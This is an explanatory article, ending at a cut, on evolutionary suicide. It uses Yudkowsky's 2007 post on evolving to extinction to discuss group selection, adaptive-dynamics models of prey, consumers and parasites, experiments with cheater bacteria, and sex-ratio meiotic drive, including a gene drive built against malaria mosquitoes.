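# Evolutionary suicide as an illustration of optimization without foresight

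## What evolutionary suicide is and what Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued

Evolutionary suicide is a process in which natural selection changes a viable population until it can no longer persist. The traits that cause the extinction spread because their carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours do. The idea predates the term. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues open *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (2007) with a 1939 passage in which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane warned that a species could become too efficient, destroy its food and starve.

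Kalle Parvinen's review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) describes a viable population that "adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist". The environment need not change except through what the population does to it. The review contrasts this with the more familiar explanation of extinction, in which the environment changes and the species fails to adapt. *Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) analyzes the familiar case in microbes whose surroundings slowly deteriorate. Without mutants the microbes are certain to die out, and they survive only if a mutant suited to the new conditions appears and takes over. Rescue becomes more likely as the product of the population's carrying capacity (the number the environment can support) and its mutation probability rises, and slower deterioration gives smaller populations a better chance.

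Biologists differ on how strictly to define evolutionary suicide. Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for*, define it strictly as deterministic evolution towards extinction in a constant environment. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) also counts species that selection pushes into a state where chance events make extinction inevitable, and lists other names for the phenomenon, including Darwinian extinction and self-extinction. Most of the support is theoretical. Evolutionary suicide occurs in a wide range of ecological models, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019), but field and laboratory biologists have paid it little attention.

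### Relative and absolute fitness

Selection can favour a type that is ruining its population because a type spreads when it multiplies faster than the other types, even if the population is shrinking. This rate of multiplication compared with the other types is called relative fitness. Whether the population grows or shrinks depends on absolute fitness, the number of surviving offspring each type leaves.

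An invented population has 1,000 asexual organisms, some restrained and some greedy. A greedy individual always leaves 20% more offspring than a restrained one, but greedy individuals damage something that everyone needs. A restrained individual leaves one offspring when no one is greedy, and 0.05 fewer for every ten percentage points of the population that is greedy. Each row below starts again from 1,000 organisms.

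| Greedy share at the start | Offspring per restrained individual | Offspring per greedy individual | Population one generation later | Greedy share one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.14 | 969 | 11.8% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 825 | 54.5% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.66 | 649 | 91.5% |

The greedy type's relative advantage is the same in every row. Once it makes up more than a third of the population it no longer replaces itself, and its share goes on rising because the restrained type is doing worse still. When only greedy individuals remain, each leaves 0.6 offspring and the population loses 40% of its number every generation. (The arithmetic assumes that a thinner population gets no relief. Often it does, since fewer mouths leave more food for each, and then the decline may stop short of zero.)

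Price's equation, a general formula for change under selection, expresses the same thing. In the simple form that Eliezer Yudkowsky gives in the blog post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the change in the average of a characteristic equals its covariance with relative fitness:

change in average z = cov(v, z)

Here z is the characteristic and v is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average, so absolute numbers cancel out. If a drought halved everybody's offspring in the first row of the table, the population would fall to about 485 instead of 969, but the greedy share would still be 11.8%.

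Kokko and Brooks give a more biological case. They imagine a gene that makes males five times as successful at mating but cuts the fecundity of females who carry it by 70%. The gene settles at 59% of the population. If a female without it has 1.75 daughters, the population still grows by 2.7% a generation. If she has 1.65, which would be more than enough without the gene, the population shrinks by about 3% a generation until it goes extinct. The decline does not create any selection against the gene.

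Whether selection removes a harmful trait before the species dies out depends partly on which sex the trait harms. The Irish elk, whose males carried antlers of up to 40 kg, is a popular example of a species that evolved to extinction, but Kokko and Brooks doubt this explanation, at least for a constant environment. Big antlers harm the male who carries them. If many such males died young, a male with smaller antlers would find many females and hardly any rivals, so selection would turn against big antlers before the males ran out. Selection doesn't correct Kokko and Brooks's mating gene in this way because the gene gives males an advantage while harming females.

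### The post and its sex-ratio example

Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Evolving to Extinction* on 16 November 2007. In it, he disputes the belief that evolution works for the good of the species. He argues that selection changes the frequency of genes in a population, and that a gene's frequency does not rise or fall according to how much the gene helps the species. If a gene has two alleles (alternative versions), their frequencies always add up to 100%, so one can gain only what the other loses, whatever happens to the number of organisms.

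The main illustration is the sex ratio. Two groups live on opposite sides of a mountain. Every mother in group A bears two sons and two daughters, while every mother in group B bears one son and three daughters. Births depend on the number of mothers, so a mother in group A has eight grandchildren through her daughters and a mother in group B has twelve, or 50% more. In the next generation the figures are 16 and 36, or 125% more. If selection favored whatever benefits the species, group B's sex ratio should be found everywhere.

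It is rare, and the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher made the reason famous in 1930. Yudkowsky gives the same explanation without naming him. Every child has one father and one mother, so males together contribute as many genes to the next generation as females do. The scarcer males are, the more each one contributes. Group B has three females to every male, so if each female bears four children, each male fathers twelve on average. A typical mother there has 24 grandchildren, twelve through her one son and twelve through her three daughters. A mutant mother who bears four sons has 48. Genes for bearing sons therefore spread, and the advantage shrinks as males become more common, until the sexes are equal in number and a son produces no more grandchildren than a daughter. Strictly, selection equalises the total resources parents put into each sex, so if sons took half as much to raise,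 the stable mix would have twice as many sons as daughters.

Nobody goes extinct in this example, and Group A's population still doubles every generation. The example shows only that selection will break down an arrangement that is better for the group, a premise Yudkowsky needs for the cases that follow.

It depends on how weak group selection is, meaning selection through the differing survival or growth of whole groups. Group B does outgrow group A, and would come to outnumber it if nobody crossed the mountain and no mutant arose. Yudkowsky takes the near-equal numbers of boys and girls in maternity wards as a sign that, in humans, selection among individuals overwhelms this effect. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he gives the general reason, using foxes that hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust the rabbits. Any fox, including the cubs of foxes that did not hold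 back, can eat the rabbits this restraint spares. A gene for restraint can spread only if C/B < F_ST, where C is the fitness the restrained animal loses, B is the fitness others gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. The margins are narrow. In one simulation Yudkowsky describes, altruists and selfish individuals coexisted when altruism reduced fitness by 3%, purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones, and groups had 25 members. Doubling either the group size or the fitness lost through altruism made selfishness universal.

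Most biologists would accept this much. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on why single-celled parasites sometimes kill themselves, also holds that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances. George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, quoted in Wilson's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), took the older, stricter position that group adaptations do not exist. Many biologists now treat selection among relatives and selection among groups as two correct ways of calculating the same change in gene frequencies, so the open question is how strong selection among groups is in a given population.

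Selection among species differs from selection among groups within a species, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *group selection update*, because migrants carry genes between groups and erase the differences, while hardly any genes pass between species. Rankin and colleagues simulated selection among species by giving each species a different incentive for wasteful fighting among its own members and removing species whose numbers fell too low. Among the survivors, the median incentive was about half its starting value when each species lived alone, and about a quarter when species also competed with one another. Extinction can thus leave behind less self-destructive species, but it doesn't protect any particular species while selection is changing it.

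### The other cases, sorted

Yudkowsky runs through half a dozen further cases without distinguishing the ways in which selection is to blame. The strict definition separates them.

In some cases, selection itself causes the collapse. The clearest example is a gene on the male sex chromosome of some mice. According to Yudkowsky, a male with this gene fathers only sons, who all inherit it. The gene therefore leaves twice as many copies as the normal version, and it keeps this advantage as females become scarce because its carriers are as likely to mate as other males. A gene for bearing daughters might not arise in time, although Fisher's argument implies that it would have a large advantage once females were scarce. Yudkowsky reports speculation that group selection keeps the male-only gene rare, and concludes that if all mice formed a single interbreeding population, this gene would become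 universal and the species would go extinct.

A virus can also evolve to extinction if competition within hosts outweighs the need for transmission. Inside a host, the fastest-replicating virus outgrows the others, but a virus that kills its host too soon does not get passed on. Yudkowsky knew of no disease that had been observed evolving to extinction, but he guessed that it had happened many times. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* models parasites that infect the same hosts and evolve in response to one another. In some simulations, one or more of them die out this way.

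Cancer is an example of evolutionary suicide if the cells of a body are counted as the population. Cancerous cells outcompete normal ones, then die when the body dies. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a similar process on a smaller scale. Some cells in the model burn sugar by glycolysis, a wasteful process that releases lactic acid. The cell population grows at first, but when glycolytic cells reach roughly 10% of the total, under the parameters chosen, the acid kills cells faster than they multiply. Yudkowsky adds that multicellular organisms can exist only because they have evolved powerful mechanisms to stop their own cells from evolving.

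The imaginary "Frodo gene" makes its carrier die to save the whole species from an extinction event. Carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, but only carriers die, so the gene becomes rarer with each sacrifice. Eventually it disappears, and the next such event wipes out the species. This doesn't apply to a gene for dying in defence of one's own young, since the young are likely to carry it. Losing the Frodo gene is not evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because selection only removes a protection and the event itself causes the extinction. In a constant environment, the species would do fine without the gene.

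Yudkowsky also speculates about the bystander effect, the finding that people help less readily when others are present. When a student seemed to be having a seizure, 85% of lone bystanders helped, compared with 31% when there were five. Yudkowsky suggests that selection may have favoured being the last to step forward, and that humanity, facing several threats to its existence, may not survive because too few people volunteer to deal with them. This is weak evidence, and he offers it as a guess.

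Kokko and Brooks distinguish such cases from suicide proper and model one of them. Suppose large antlers win mates in good years, but an occasional catastrophe kills every male that has them. A suitable mutation takes hold about once a century and needs 500 years to become universal. If catastrophes come less than 20 years apart on average, the expected time to extinction exceeds 10^25 years, because each one kills the vulnerable males before the trait can become universal. If catastrophes are very rare, the first one almost certainly wipes out the population. Frequent catastrophes protect this population because they kill only the vulnerable males. Frequent danger would not preserve the Frodo gene, whose benefits go to everyone, so Yudkowsky can argue that the gene vanishes even where mortal threats recur regularly.

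Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, and they spread even though they cause harmful mutations. They make up about half of the maize genome, and one family, the P elements, spread through every population of a fruit fly species within about 50 years. Yudkowsky says that transposons do a species no good, but he doesn't say that they cause extinction.

### Would selection really perfect DNA copying?

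Biologists know a good deal about one more case worth testing. Suppose a sexual species acquires a mechanism that copies DNA without error. Most mutations are harmful, so the perfect copiers have healthier offspring. Their descendants can still gain the rare useful mutation by interbreeding with error-prone lines. Perfect copying becomes universal. Ten thousand years later an ice age comes, the species cannot adapt, and it dies out. Here too an outside shock causes the extinction, and until then the population is, if anything, healthier than before.

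The argument is right that selection favours accurate copying and does not preserve mutation for future needs. The biologist Jerry Coyne likewise observes in *The irony of natural selection* (2015) that selection, by favouring DNA repair, works towards eliminating the variation it depends on. Yet mutation persists everywhere, and Coyne thinks this is most probably because evolution does not produce perfect adaptations.

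Two obstacles keep selection from eliminating copying errors. Accuracy takes time and energy, because a cell must check its copies and correct them, and each improvement helps less than the one before. If errors harm one offspring in ten, halving the error rate spares about one in twenty, and halving it again spares about one in forty. The benefit keeps shrinking towards zero, while the checking takes no less time or energy. Even if checking took neither, selection would eventually become too weak to improve accuracy further. In a finite population, gene frequencies also change by chance, which geneticists call drift, and an advantage much smaller than about one over the population size makes almost no difference to a gene's fate. Accuracy should therefore stop improving before errors reach zero, once the benefit of further gains is too small to outweigh the time and energy they require or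 to overcome drift.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment avoids both obstacles by assuming that the mechanism appears fully formed and carries no fitness penalty. The ice age is also less certain to be fatal than the story suggests, because a large sexual population keeps old genetic variation for many generations after new mutations stop, and could use it to adapt. The thought experiment still shows that no process inside the species accounts for the value of future mutations, but the scenario is unlikely to have actually happened.

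### Where the post stands, and the word "foresight"

In the edited sequence *The Simple Math of Evolution*, the post is fifth of twelve, between *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which covers the conditions cumulative selection needs, and *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. The posts first appeared in a different order. In the archive of Yudkowsky's 2007 posts, the group-selection post is dated 7 November and the one on corporations and nanodevices 17 November, so the original readers had already read why group selection is usually weak when they reached the mice and the Frodo gene.

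*Evolving to Extinction* does not mention AI or the mathematical models of evolutionary suicide, although theorists had been publishing such models since the 1990s and Parvinen had reviewed them two years earlier. It also does not use the word "foresight", which comes from the opening post of the sequence, *An Alien God* (2007). Yudkowsky writes there that "Evolution has no foresight" while explaining why the human retina is built back to front. His explanation is that a human engineer can plan several changes together, but evolution cannot keep a change that blinds the animal today, even if it would lead to a better eye later.

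The idea that the extinction post is a lesson about lack of foresight is therefore an interpretation, and it fits some of the post's cases better than others. It fits perfect copying well, because the harm is thousands of years away and nothing in the process detects it. It fits the mice less well, because a mouse gene that could somehow predict the end of the species, and therefore produced daughters as well as sons, would still lose ground to the version that produced only sons.

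## How competition can destroy the environment a population depends on

In most models of evolutionary suicide, the damage happens through the environment. A trait spreads because it wins its carriers more food, light or safety, leaving less for everyone as it becomes common. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. In his example, each herder gains by putting one more animal on a shared pasture, but all the herders lose when everyone does it. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, give trees as an example. A taller tree gets more sunlight and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height. But growing wood takes energy that could have gone into seeds, so the forest produces fewer seeds as the average tree gets taller.

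A population can decline in this way without dying out. Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish gradual deterioration, in which a population keeps shrinking until chance events wipe it out, from evolutionary suicide, in which evolution takes the population past a threshold beyond which it cannot persist. Three ideas explain how such a threshold arises.

Invasion fitness is the long-term growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment set by the established type. A rare mutant hardly affects its surroundings, so its growth rate depends only on the conditions the established type has created. If that rate is positive, the mutant can spread and take over. Invasion fitness doesn't measure what the environment will be like once the mutant is common.

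An Allee effect, named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, occurs when individuals do worse in a sparse population, for instance because they can't find mates. If the effect is strong, a population below a threshold density dies out, while one above it settles at a healthy density.

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in a trait changes the population's possible long-term states. In the simplest case, the density at which the population is stable falls as the trait evolves, until it meets the threshold below which the population dies out. Beyond that point, neither the stable density nor the threshold exists, and extinction is the only possible long-term state.

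### Prey that evolve to hide

In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published the earliest example, a model of prey that evolve to spend less time feeding. Vitale and Kisdi, in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, write it as

dn/dt = [B(c) − d − δn − cβp / (1 + cβhn)] × n

Here n is the density of the prey and c is their foraging effort, such as the time they spend out feeding. B(c) is the birth rate, which rises with effort but levels off. Prey die from causes other than predation at the rate d + δn, which increases with crowding. The fraction is each animal's risk of being eaten, where p is the density of predators, β is how readily they catch prey, and h is how long a predator takes to eat and digest a catch. The quantity 1/(1 + cβhn) is the share of predators that are hunting at any moment.

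An animal that forages a little less than its neighbours has fewer young but meets fewer predators. If predators are common enough, the lower risk outweighs the lost births, and selection reduces foraging. Once all the prey forage less, predators catch them less often, so fewer predators are busy eating and more are hunting. Each hour of foraging becomes more dangerous, which favours foraging even less. Meanwhile, the prey have fewer young, and as their numbers fall, still more predators are free to hunt.

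The table uses Matsuda and Abrams's values for the prey, with a predator density of 0.478.

| Foraging effort | Births per head | Predators hunting | Deaths to predators per head | Prey density | Threshold density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 12% | 0.22 | 1.92 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 17% | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 22% | 0.27 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

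By the last row, the prey have halved their foraging, yet predators kill them at a higher rate than at the start. The healthy density now equals the threshold. Selection for less foraging is about four times as strong as in the first row, so the next mutant that forages less spreads, and the population collapses.

This only works because p is fixed, which requires a generalist predator that lives mainly on other species and stays just as common when this prey becomes scarce. A specialist would starve as its prey declined, and the surviving prey would be safer. Vitale and Kisdi point out that with a specialist the equations have only one state in which both species survive, either steady or cycling, so that state has no threshold to collide with. They also found a less direct route to extinction when the predator eats two kinds of prey. The evolving prey first changes in a way that lets another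 prey species move in. The newcomer feeds the predator, and the evolving prey can then drive itself extinct.

### Why the drop is usually sudden

The prey in the table are still at almost half their original density just before they vanish. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) shows that, in a wide class of models, evolutionary suicide requires a sudden drop like this. Selection must also still be driving the population towards the point of collapse when it gets there. The drop is sudden on an evolutionary timescale, but the final decline can take many generations.

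A small calculation, simplified from Dieckmann and Ferrière, shows why a gradual decline to zero is different. Suppose a population of size N with trait x grows at the rate (x − k) − N per head, where k is the trait value at which it can no longer survive. Its numbers settle at N = x − k, which shrinks smoothly to nothing as x falls towards k. A rare mutant with trait y then grows at

(y − k) − (x − k) = y − x

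Only mutants with a higher trait value can spread, and they move the population away from the edge. Close to a gradual edge, almost no competitors remain, so a mutant can do better only by coping better in an almost empty environment, which also helps the population. A mutant can gain at its competitors' expense at a sudden edge, where many of them remain.

*Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) describes an exception in infectious disease. In its models, each host meets the same number of others however few hosts remain. This is roughly true of sexually transmitted infections, because hosts seek out partners, and of herds, which bunch together as they shrink. How well a germ spreads then depends on the fraction of hosts that are uninfected, which need not change as hosts become rare. The germ can evolve in a way that takes host numbers smoothly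 down to zero, and it dies with them. Gyllenberg and Parvinen's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that invasion fitness is defined at extinction. Here it is undefined, because with no hosts left the uninfected fraction is zero divided by zero.

In one of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, a germ drives its hosts extinct by becoming milder. Infected hosts then live longer and pass it to more others, but they have fewer young than healthy hosts. Eventually so many are infected that births no longer make up for deaths. Real hosts would probably meet less often once very few were left, so the last of them would die out only by chance.

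### Extinction when selection always picks the better type

Optimizing selection, in which the type that scores higher on one fixed measure always wins, is less common than it sounds. Among side-blotched lizards, for example, territorial males beat males that guard their mates, guarders beat sneakers, and sneakers beat territorial males, so no single score can rank the three. Where such a score does exist, each winner can live in conditions too poor for the type it replaced, so evolutionary suicide might seem impossible. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that, under optimizing selection, evolution cannot cause extinction by making a steady state collide with a threshold.

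Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, showed that selection can also drive a population extinct while maximizing a score. Once an established type's numbers have settled, its long-run growth rate is zero. If its score has gone up and its growth rate is still zero, the environment must have worsened by just enough to cancel the improvement. Selection that maximizes the score therefore also minimizes the quality of the environment. For example, when consumers compete for a single food, the winner is the one that can live on the least, and it eats the food down to that level.

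In Parvinen and Dieckmann's first model, consumers harvest a resource that has an Allee effect. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if it falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively always outcompete those that harvest less. When the harvesting intensity is 0.15, the resource stays steady at 0.74. As the intensity approaches 0.2238, the resource's average density is still about 0.5, four times the threshold, but both populations swing more and more widely as the consumers multiply, deplete the resource, starve and recover. Just past 0.2238, the cycle breaks down and both species go extinct.

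Their second model is simple enough to work by hand. A population of density x has, in the next generation, the density

next x = s·x²·e^(−x)

Each individual therefore leaves s·x·e^(−x) offspring. The factor x represents the Allee effect, e^(−x) represents the harm done by crowding, and s is the growth rate, which evolves. Two types living together experience the same x, so the ratio of their offspring per individual depends only on s. An individual with s = 16 leaves 6.7% more offspring than one with s = 15 at any density and in any mixture, so selection always raises s.

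The next generation is largest when x is 2. With s = 15, its size is 15 × 4 × e^(−2), or about 8.1. This population is badly overcrowded and falls to 0.29 a generation later. The threshold, about 0.07, is the low density at which each individual leaves exactly one offspring. Since 0.29 is above the threshold, the population recovers, passing through 0.97, 5.3 and 2.1 before returning to about 8.1.

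| Growth rate s | Largest population | Population one generation later | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 19.63 | 10.6 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 20.5 | 11.1 | 0.038 | 0.051 |

With s = 20.5, the population can rise to 11.1 and then fall to 0.038, which is below the threshold. It then declines through 0.029, 0.017 and 0.006 towards zero. The critical value of s is about 19.63, where the worst crash ends exactly at the threshold. Above that value, a population may fluctuate for some time before it reaches a peak high enough to cause a fatal crash.

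Raising s lowers the threshold because it makes the population better at recovering from low numbers. Between s = 15 and s = 20.5, the threshold falls by less than a third, but the low point after the largest peak falls by 87%. The quality of the environment, measured as the long-run geometric average of x·e^(−x), must equal 1/s while the population persists, so it declines steadily from 0.067 at s = 15 to 0.051 at the critical value. Each new type is better than the last at every density by the same standard, but the population still goes extinct.

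The model could apply only to populations whose numbers swing violently, and Parvinen and Dieckmann mention a suggestion that sexual reproduction makes such swings less likely. But *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (2016) describes another model, of how individuals choose places to live, in which evolution usually stabilizes the population but sometimes drives it extinct through the same kind of crash. Anyone managing such a population could miss the danger, because numbers need not decline gradually beforehand. The warning would instead be a change in the size or timing of the swings.

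### Experiments with cheating bacteria

The closest experimental tests use bacteria that depend on something they make together. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority become tough spores. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, make few spores on their own, but in a mixed group they exploit the others and make more than their share.

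In an experiment published in 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed initially rare cheaters with a cooperative strain of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* and put the mixtures through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheater strains persisted alongside the cooperators. Others became so common that spore production crashed, and then either the cheaters disappeared and the cooperators recovered, or the whole population died out. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) describes crashes and occasional extinctions as a repeated finding in this species.

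In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) ran a cleaner test with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed the bacteria gelatin, which the cells can use only after some of them release enzymes that break it down. Cheaters save resources by not making the enzymes. The cultures grew in a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows while old culture flows out, so a population that takes longer than 5.8 hours to double gets washed away. In an ordinary flask, cheaters can stop growth, but the existing cells remain, which is one reason experimenters have seldom seen a complete collapse.

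Lynn and colleagues grew two cultures without added cheaters and started four others with 10% cheaters. The first two stayed at a stable density for eight days. Three of the other four fell below the limit of detection, and the fourth fell to about a sixth of the density of the first two. In the three that collapsed, cells that made no enzyme had risen to around 80% of the population.

Because the researchers added the cheaters themselves, these experiments show that selection can make a ruinous type common, but not that a healthy population will produce one and let it spread. In the *Pseudomonas* cultures without added cheaters, new mutants that made no enzyme appeared, but they had reached only 3% and 5% when the experiment ended after eight days. The experiment may have been too short, because a theorem in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (2017) shows that even a tiny number of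 cheaters eventually drives the population to extinction. One of the collapsed cultures comes closer to the full process of evolutionary suicide. A cheater that had apparently arisen in the vessel displaced the introduced one, although the introduced cheaters had already started the decline.

Mixing strains can also cause extinction without this kind of cheating. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) paired nine natural *Myxococcus* strains from distant places, all able to make spores. Most pairs harmed each other, and some mixtures died out completely. This is better described as conflict between strains from different populations than as one population evolving to extinction.

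A microbe can poison its own surroundings without evolving. The Cosmos magazine article *Self-destructive microbe species can commit “ecological suicide”* describes bacteria that acidify their medium until they die. This can happen in a single growth spurt, without a new genetic type replacing an old one. But the researchers suggested that selection might have originally produced the behavior, because fast, acid-producing metabolism benefits an individual when food is scarce and harms the group only when the population is dense.

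More recent work has added models and ways of avoiding collapse, but no clear case of a population evolving its own cheaters and going extinct because of them. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) describes a model in which a plant and a fungus that normally trade nutrients can start withholding what the other needs. When this happens, each gains by weakening the other, and both evolve to extinction.

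### Extinctions in nature, and what prevents them

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. A 2005 review by Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre includes a 1999 calculation by William Muir and Richard Howard, who argued that a growth gene engineered into fish could wipe out a wild population if large males won more matings while fewer of their young survived. Dieckmann and Ferrière note the resemblance to evolutionary suicide but distinguish the two, because a gene that people insert in one step isn't a product of gradual evolution.

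*Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as broader candidates. Each can benefit individuals while making their species more likely to die out. But a higher risk of extinction is not enough to show evolutionary suicide, because a self-fertilizing plant, like the perfect DNA copiers in Yudkowsky's ice age, might die out only when conditions change.

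To establish a case of evolutionary suicide, a biologist would have to show that the trait was spreading under selection, that its spread lowered the population's growth, and that no outside change was enough to explain the extinction. Fossils may record the trait, but they rarely settle the other two points. Even in the laboratory the cause can be hard to find. In one long-running population of *E. coli*, some bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate, and a lineage without that ability lived beside them until it went extinct. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (2015) describes experiments that replayed this evolution, and attributes the extinction to a random catastrophe, possibly something as ordinary as soap left in a flask, rather than to competition, the more obvious explanation. Evolutionary suicide could therefore be common among extinct species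 without anyone being able to tell.

The simplest reason evolutionary suicide might be rare is that traits that harm the population usually harm the individual too. This protects the population only if it stops selection before the effective growth rate reaches the critical value, which is 19.63 in the second model. Suppose that survival in that model were multiplied by 1 − s/60. Selection would then stop at s = 30, where the effective growth rate is 30 × ½ = 15, and the population would be safe. With a milder factor of 1 − s/100, selection would stop at s = 50, where the effective rate is 25, well past the critical value.

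Spatial structure can also help restraint spread, since individuals that stay near where they were born live among relatives. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) tested an extreme version in engineered *E. coli*. In the presence of an antibiotic, cooperators died and released an enzyme that broke it down, while cheaters released none. Dividing the bacteria into groups founded by only one or two cells favoured the cooperators, because most of the enzyme then went to other cooperators.

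Other species, or other members of the same one, may evolve in response. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a model in which males' harassment of females would drive the population extinct if the females did not evolve resistance. *Myxococcus* cooperators that had long lived with cheaters evolved a way to suppress them, according to *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024). In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a predator whose young and adults eat different foods evolves to specialize in one stage of life until the other stage can no longer cope. If the adults also eat the young, the predator evolves a compromise between the two stages and survives.

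Variation within a population can also delay extinction. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe sexual populations in which the most extreme individuals already have traits beyond the limit at which a population can persist. These individuals fail to reproduce, which reduces crowding for the rest, so the population can stay near the limit for a while. The less variation it has, the closer it comes to extinction, and it dies out once enough of the variation is gone.

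## How genes that distort the sex ratio can end a population

A population can go extinct with plenty of food and few predators if it runs out of females, or of males. Meiotic drive can cause this. It occurs when a gene passes to more than half of its carrier's offspring by disabling rival sperm or eggs. (Meiosis is the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, and it normally gives each of an animal's two copies of a gene an even chance.)

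A driving gene's effect on the sex ratio depends on which chromosome carries it. In mammals and many insects, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y, so sperm carrying an X produce daughters and sperm carrying a Y produce sons. If a driver on the Y disables X-bearing sperm, the male carrying it has only sons, who all inherit it. If a driver on the X disables Y-bearing sperm, the male has only daughters. A driver on any other chromosome usually leaves the sex ratio even, because the sperm it disables are as likely to carry an X as a Y.

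Fisher's argument that selection favours the scarcer sex does not apply to a driver on the Y. It depends on counting grandchildren through both sons and daughters, which is right for a gene that both can inherit. But daughters do not inherit their father's Y, so they add no copies of it however many children they have.

### Hamilton's calculation

In 1967 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton calculated the effect of a driving Y chromosome on a population. In his model, each female has two offspring, which keeps the population steady until the driver appears. Mating is random, so driver males find mates as often as normal males do. The population starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and one of the males carries the driver.

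A female who mates with a normal male has one son and one daughter on average, while a female who mates with a driver male has two driver sons. Driver males therefore leave twice as many sons as normal males, and only normal males leave daughters:

driver males per normal male, next generation = 2 × driver males per normal male now

females, next generation = females now × share of males that are normal

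| Generation | Males with the driver | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 | 1,001 |
| 8 | 20% | 783 | 983 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 | 834 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 | 340 |
| 14 | 94% | 1.4 | 25 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.08 | 3 |

After five generations the population has lost only 3% of its females, but in generation 15, as Hamilton found, the expected number of females falls below one. The driver's relative advantage is twofold throughout.

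Hamilton admitted that two offspring per female was a severe assumption, but higher fertility would delay extinction only slightly. If each female had four offspring and crowding did no harm, the population would grow to more than 400,000 females, but the expected number of females would still fall below one in generation 18.

A driving X spreads about a third as fast, partly because it has no advantage in the generations it spends in females. It makes the population grow at first, since driver males father two daughters each instead of one. The population later declines because there are too few males to fertilise all the females. Hamilton assumed that a male could fertilise at most two females, and in his calculation some females began to go unmated in generation 27. If males can mate more often, the decline starts later.

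### Flies in cages

Terrence Lyttle tested the Y case in fruit flies in 1977. He used a driver called Segregation Distorter, which normally sits on another chromosome, and joined that chromosome to the Y so that the two were inherited together. Males with this combination fathered only sons. When Lyttle put them in cages with normal flies, the populations generally died out within about seven generations. The driver's advantage was between twofold and fourfold and did not depend on how common it was at the start. It worked less well against wild-type populations that already contained suppressors, which are genes that block a driver.

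Price, Hurst and Wedell (2010), in *Polyandry prevents extinction*, used a driver that occurs naturally on the X chromosome of another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. In some populations they let females mate with several males, and in others with only one. According to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*, five of the twelve single-mating populations went extinct within fifteen generations because they ran out of males, one of them in nine. None of the multiple-mating populations died out.

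This is closer to evolutionary suicide in nature than Lyttle's experiment, because the driver occurred naturally. But the researchers had kept the females from their usual behaviour, which turned out to protect them. A population of *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State may be a case from the wild. In *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, Simoni, Hammond and colleagues (2020) attribute the population's crash to a natural X driver. In *X-linked meiotic drive can boost population size and persistence*, Mackintosh, Pomiankowski and Scott say only that biologists may have observed such an extinction there.

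### Drivers built to eliminate mosquitoes

Only female mosquitoes bite, so a driver that produces males could reduce malaria even before it eliminated the population. Simoni and colleagues built one for *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa. They put it on an ordinary chromosome rather than the Y because these mosquitoes shut down their sex chromosomes while making sperm, which is when the driver needs to be active.

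One part of their construct makes an enzyme that shreds the X chromosome in developing sperm, so about 93% of a carrier male's offspring are sons. The other part uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to copy the whole construct onto the matching chromosome, so at least 96% of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. The researchers inserted the construct into a gene called *doublesex*, which females need to develop normally, so females with two copies cannot bite or reproduce.

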